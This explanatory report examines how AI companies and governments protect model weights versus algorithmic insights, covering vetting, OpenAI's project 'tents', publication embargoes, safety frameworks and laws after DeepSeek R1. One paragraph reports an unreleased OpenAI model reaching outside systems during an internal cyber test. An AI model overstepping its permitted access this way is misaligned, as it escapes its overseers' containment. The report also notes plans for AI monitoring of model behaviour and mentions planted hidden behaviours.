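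Even so, the count gives a rough idea of how ISL5 would affect a company. ISL5 limits access to people cleared by one country, and American clearances normally require citizenship. If the ten developers of the recipe were a random sample of those top specialists, about six would come from abroad, and the chance that all ten were American would be about 1 in 20,000 (0.37^10). The company would have to exclude from the project any inventors from abroad who had not become citizens, and they would still know how the recipe worked. A clearance rule can therefore protect future insights much better than existing ones.

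New rules that make researchers resign could cause leaks, because those researchers take what they know to their next employer, which might be abroad. If a rule keeps out one possible spy but drives out 20 researchers, it may spread more knowledge than it protects.

Some restrictions would fall unequally even on people who stayed. A ban on travel to countries with aggressive intelligence services would make an American-born researcher miss a few conferences, but it may stop a Chinese-born colleague from visiting her parents. Having to report relationships would also be more intrusive for people whose families live abroad. Given Harris and Harris's warning about family ties to China, security staff would most want to watch these people, who would also have the most reason to feel that their employer doesn't trust them.

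Publication limits probably matter less than they once did, because the leading American companies had already stopped publishing most of their best methods. Researchers still use papers to show other employers what they can do. ISL4 would require security staff to review researchers' blog posts and social media profiles as well. Competitors can also use author lists to recruit. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior posts.

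How much vetting companies already do is in dispute. Coxon says that AI laboratories vet people far less than defence contractors do, because they prioritise hiring talent quickly from around the world, according to NDTV. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for such risk. Coxon had left Anthropic only about two months before the company made its statement, so both may be describing the same practices but judging them by different standards.

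In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Checks on identity and work history would catch the impostors without excluding any nationality. Pressure on existing staff requires other measures, such as regular contact with a security officer whom employees trust enough to tell when someone approaches them. A nationality rule would miss Americans whose debts or secrets make them vulnerable to pressure.

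Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security if they vet people according to risk. Their proposal is close to Aschenbrenner's and milder than the hiring limits that Coxon would consider.

It is reasonable to worry that strict rules would drive researchers away, but there is little public evidence of how many would leave. Defence laboratories recruit scientists under such rules, though mostly citizens of their own country. Meta's restrictions are milder. According to Constantin, its Superintelligence Lab is in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Researchers inside can still talk freely to one another, so the closed building probably burdens them less than rules about travel and private life would.

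A company could try formal compartments on one team before adopting them more widely. It could leave a comparable team as it was and compare the two teams' resignations, declined job offers and project times over a year. The results would be rough, because teams differ and news of the experiment would spread, but they would be better than Aschenbrenner's 10%.

### What a company has to start early

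ISL4 and ISL5 take years to put in place. Shielded buildings must be constructed and sometimes officially accredited, clearances depend on government agencies, and separate suppliers need their own contracts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need even ISL3 within several years to begin preparing their buildings, personnel screening and supply chains now. They suggest that companies considering the top two levels ask national security agencies for help.

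Aschenbrenner expected the government to demand strict security eventually, and thought a sudden crackdown would slow research more than a gradual change. For example, a company that isolates its network before it has to can let people keep working from home at first, then try a second secure office nearer to where they live and see whether they use it. If it waits until a state is attacking, its security staff will have no time to experiment and will probably ban working from home.

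## Did companies and governments change what they protect after R1?

American companies had begun to hide their methods well before DeepSeek released R1. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. R1 could have sped up this move toward secrecy, or it could have changed which assets companies and governments formally promised to protect.

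### OpenAI's clampdown

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security, citing several unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had been strengthening its defences since 2024 and moved faster after R1 came out, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of the article. One person close to the security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

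"Information tenting" does the most to protect ideas. OpenAI puts a project in a "tent", and only staff cleared for that project may see its code and data or talk about it. The best-known example is o1, codenamed Strawberry, which people working on it could discuss only with colleagues who were also in the tent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Tenting resembles the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend from ISL3 upwards, but OpenAI was already using it in 2024, before R1 existed.

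The other reported measures protect a mixture of assets.

| Measure | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Tents around projects | Methods, code and plans |
| Some computers cut off from outside networks | Weights, and any code stored there |
| No internet connection for internal systems without explicit approval | Weights |
| Stricter entry rules at data centres | Weights |
| Fingerprint checks for sensitive rooms | Whatever is in the room, including conversations |
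| Closer vetting of staff | Methods and weights |
| Measures against distillation | The model's outputs |

The press accounts also differ about what OpenAI was protecting. The Decoder says the internet rule protects weights, and OODA Loop gives weights as its example of the intellectual property at stake. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says the tents limit access to "sensitive algorithms". The clampdown is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had come to prioritize protecting ideas over weights.

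It is also uncertain how much R1 contributed to these changes. OpenAI said that they were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident had prompted them. Before R1, it had appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA, to its board in June 2024, and Dane Stuckey, previously at the software company Palantir, as head of information security that October. American officials had also warned technology start-ups in 2024 that China and other foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek was about distillation, which tents and fingerprint scanners do not prevent.

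OpenAI's internal secrecy around o1 seems to have done little to delay competitors. Reuters reported o1's codename, Strawberry, in July 2024, two months before the model's release, after seeing an internal document. If DeepSeek found its own training recipe, as the public evidence suggests, even perfect secrecy might not have delayed R1.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that tenting also made it harder for OpenAI's teams to collaborate. A person quoted there said that at first "you either had everything or nothing", and that the company later began giving people access to the particular things they needed. This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of a data-team researcher who needs one fact from a recipe and has no reason to see the rest.

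### Limits on publishing

Google DeepMind made the clearest move after R1 towards protecting ideas. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish and held back for six months generative AI papers it considered strategic. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Former staff complained that the limits hurt careers.

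An embargo protects only methods, and it costs far less than isolated networks or secure buildings. Open-weight models can trail closed ones by six months, so a paper delayed that long would often appear when competitors were about to catch up anyway. The embargo doesn't stop researchers from leaving with what they know, and competitors could still work out the method from a product. As with OpenAI, the timing does not show that R1 caused the change, because Google had already been competing with ChatGPT for more than two years.

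### What the companies have promised

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle models that become dangerous. These usually include promises about security. The table shows which asset each document names.

| Document | Date | Asset named | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Frontier Model Security* | July 2023 | Models and weights, "and the research that feeds into them" | Both |
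| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, first version | May 2024 | Model weights | Weights |
| Anthropic, planned security controls | October 2024 | Weights, "training techniques and hyperparameters" | Both |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | April 2025 | Models that reach a "High" level of capability | The model |
| Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* | May 2025 | "Protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained" | Weights |
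| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, third version | September 2025 | Model weights | Weights |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | July 2026 | "Theft of model weights" | Weights |
| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap | October 2026 | "Model weights, model training, etc." | Both |

The documents companies wrote after January 2025 don't mention ideas more often than the earlier ones, which suggests that R1 did not persuade companies to prioritize protecting ideas. Before R1, only Anthropic's documents named research or training methods, and its binding commitments since then have concentrated on weights.

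In *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic asked governments and developers to protect both weights and algorithmic insights. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the controls it planned in October 2024, three months before R1. They included several levels of staff clearance and limits on who could see training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for a training run). Anthropic also planned to monitor access to weights and other valuable intellectual property, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and search its premises for hidden listening devices, which protects conversations far more than files. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

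Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are meant to protect model weights. That month, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

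Anthropic's explanation addressed only the danger that many people might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. It thought that a technique for getting around a public model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That argument is reasonable for weapons but does not carry over to algorithmic insights, because specialists consider people the main route by which insights escape. The standard was never meant to cover that route, and four months after R1 Anthropic reduced what coverage it did provide.

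### A project that Anthropic did not choose

In February 2026 Anthropic considered a project to identify its "most valuable algorithmic IP" and find a way to protect it better. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists it among seven candidates for ambitious security research. Other candidates were continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even Anthropic's own researchers would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the weights.

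In April Anthropic chose two projects. One was a small prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model. Anthropic did not choose the project on algorithmic secrets, though it may have been pursuing that work elsewhere. The fact that the project was a candidate still implies that in February 2026 the company had no complete inventory of its most valuable secrets, which would be the first step in deciding how to guard them.

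The isolation project would protect ideas as well as weights. In May, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

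By October Anthropic had changed course somewhat. It reported in a roadmap update (Anthropic, 2026) that it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it gave no figures, and that it would soon run some inference systems in isolated environments. Inference needs the weights but not the researchers or their notes, so it is the easiest work to isolate, and starting there protects weights first.

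The October roadmap also sets two broader goals. By July 2027, Anthropic wants to complete most of a long list of improvements against attempts to compromise its weights and its training. By January 2027, it wants central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. These records might catch an employee who copies a recipe, but a single archive of all the company's research would also be an attractive target for thieves.

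### Secrecy inside the company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed who may read the company's full safety analysis. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and redacts sensitive passages, including details of its training methods. Until July 2026 it promised to share the complete text with all staff who held regular clearance. It now promises the complete text to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation, especially as the company grew.

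This does restrict ideas, but only modestly. At the 1% yearly risk per person in the earlier illustration, a secret known to 200 people has an 87% chance of leaking within a year. With only ten readers, a leak would be far less likely, but few employees could notice if the public version of a report were misleading. Anthropic set a minimum of 200 readers so that enough employees could object.

The same conflict affects outsiders. When a report on a highly capable model has heavy redactions, Anthropic will let independent reviewers see almost all of it. The reviewers are not allowed to publish confidential details such as the model's architecture, size or cost, so readers would have to trust their judgement on any risk that comes from how Anthropic trained the model.

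### Why the promises follow the model

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks have the same basic structure as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities and applies security controls when a model reaches the "High" level. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, this applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Google DeepMind matches its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, and its stated concern is that someone might take the weights.

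A rule of this kind takes effect when a dangerous model exists. Companies develop the methods for building a model before that, which was Aschenbrenner's main reason for protecting secrets first, and none of the frameworks has a trigger that early. A company could follow its framework exactly and still leave the recipe for its next model in a chat channel open to all staff.

The frameworks may still understate how carefully companies guard their methods. They exist to reassure the public about catastrophic harm, and stolen weights are closer to causing it because a thief can use them immediately. A stolen recipe mostly hurts the company that owned it, so the company has its own reasons to protect it without having to promise anyone that it will. OpenAI's tents became public through a newspaper report based on unnamed sources, which is probably how such measures usually become known.

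Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry prioritize protecting weights, even for models that would produce many new methods. Its highest threshold covers models that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights of such models roughly at RAND's fourth security level, but it does not commit to doing so alone. It recommends no corresponding level for the methods the models would discover.

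By the second half of 2026, the risk that models would act outside their intended limits had begun to drive new controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Aschenbrenner had doubted that a company would voluntarily slow its research for the sake of security. OpenAI did so to contain its models, but there is no public example of a company accepting a comparable delay to protect its methods from spies.

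### What governments have chosen to protect

Public rules lean even more clearly towards weights.

| Measure | Date | Asset named |
|---|---|---|
| US national security memorandum on AI | October 2024 | AI developers' inventions |
| US export rule on "AI diffusion" | January 2025, withdrawn May 2025 | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
| NSA guidance on AI data security | May 2025 | Data used to train and run AI systems |
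| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill | June 2025 | Weights and other sensitive details of advanced AI |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Unreleased model weights |
| US AI Action Plan | July 2025 | AI companies' talent, intellectual property and systems |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Unreleased model weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, in force January 2027 | Model weights |

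The export rule was the most direct attempt to control weights. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. It would have required a licence to send the weights of a closed model to much of the world if training the model had taken more than 10^26 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about one twenty-fifth of that, so the rule would not have covered R1 even if its weights had been closed. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, saying it was burdensome and would stifle innovation.

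The rule did not restrict open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open one. The EU's code similarly exempts developers from its security commitment for models less capable than one anybody can download. Both exemptions rest on the point that a thief gains little from a model with a free substitute, so each strong open release, including R1, reduces the number of closed models the rules would protect.

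The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in March 2025, would have extended the security commitment to information critical to a model's training, including algorithmic insights, training data and code. The final version, published in July, concentrates on the model and its weights. Companies sign the code voluntarily, though signing helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

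California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law protects ideas by letting developers leave trade secrets out of the framework. Developers must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

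In its June recommendations for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, even if no one was harmed. A stolen training recipe would not count under either definition. The RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, similarly included theft of weights among the incidents to report. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

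The similarity arises partly because the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. That paper is by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices fit the legal requirements. The framework sorts the dangers into cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has a separate section on security. A competitor's theft of a method fits none of these four categories.

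Weights are also easier to write rules about. A regulator can define the weights of a particular model and ask who has access to them. It would be much harder to define algorithmic insights in law without missing most of them or covering ordinary knowledge in the field.

The law does protect ideas, but mostly after a theft. It can punish the thief, but it can't take a method back from a competitor that has already learned it. American trade-secret law covers a training recipe if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that uses information tents and access lists also strengthens its case in court. Linwei Ding's conviction and the sanctions on his company rest on this kind of protection.

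The US documents that do mention ideas or people mostly offer help and impose few duties. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, signed before R1, told agencies to give AI developers the intelligence they needed to secure their inventions. The AI Action Plan, published six months after R1, told defence, security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. The House bill would direct the NSA to write a security guide for developers that covers weights, staff vetting and protection against espionage. None of these documents sets a standard that a company could fail to meet in guarding its methods.

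Two newer measures, Representative Huizenga's proposed sanctions and the warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, deal with copying a model through its answers rather than with protecting weights or algorithmic insights. If R1 changed American policy, the change is most visible in these measures. The allegation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models drew legislators' attention to model outputs, which no earlier proposal had treated as something to guard from a foreign state.

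### The danger of choosing one asset at a time

Sherman (2025) warns in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that policymakers tend to focus on one component and then jump to another. In the late 2010s, officials in Washington widely believed that the country with the most training data would lead in AI. By 2025 their attention had moved to model weights, though training data mattered as much as ever.

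The shift in attention from training data to model weights affected policy. When the focus was on training data, many policy papers and industry lobbyists argued for weak privacy laws so that the United States could collect as much data as China. When the focus moved to weights, the discussion turned to how China's limits on sending data abroad protected its technology. Privacy and security rules that had seemed a handicap now looked useful because they also make weights harder to steal.

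Sherman lists seven components that need protection: training data, testing data, models, architectures, weights, and the APIs and SDKs that other programs use to reach a model. He argues that existing standards for encryption, access control and monitoring can protect many of these, and that many organisations have yet to apply them. He thinks these standards deal poorly with poisoned training data and hidden behaviours planted in a model.

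Commentators had argued that ideas mattered more, but eight months after R1's release he found that many discussions in Washington think tanks still centred on weights.

The warning would apply equally to a sudden swing from weights to ideas. It is less useful to a company that has already adopted the standard precautions and must decide how to spend its next $10 million. Sherman's seven components also leave out most of what this dispute is about. Architecture is the only one that is itself design knowledge. Training recipes and staff experience are missing because he treats human talent as a separate part of the supply chain and limits his paper to data.

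### How China treats its own researchers

China's reported restrictions apply to people. In 2025 the authorities unofficially advised AI specialists to avoid non-essential travel to the United States and allied countries, according to press reports summarised by The Decoder. DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. The Chinese government has published no such rule, and it is unclear from the reports how many people are affected.

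The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials feared travelling specialists might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that a foreign government might detain the specialists and use them in negotiations, as Beijing believes happened to Huawei's finance chief, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at American request. Only the first fear concerns secrets. A third possible motive is to stop foreign companies from hiring the researchers.

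Passport controls at DeepSeek could protect its unpublished training data and code, and what its staff know but have not written down. They cannot be meant to protect R1's weights, which the company released publicly. China's measures are therefore consistent with the view that the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads, and they go further than anything reported at an American company. A Chinese researcher without a passport has fewer choices than an American one, who could resign over a travel ban and join a competitor.

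Restrictions of this kind also harm the country that uses them. Researchers who stay at home miss conferences where they might learn what foreign laboratories are doing, and ambitious students may leave early, before they know anything the state would want to protect. The restrictions could also hurt the United States more than the loss of a few secrets would, because if Beijing keeps more of the next generation of researchers at home, American companies will lose recruits that no security measure can replace.
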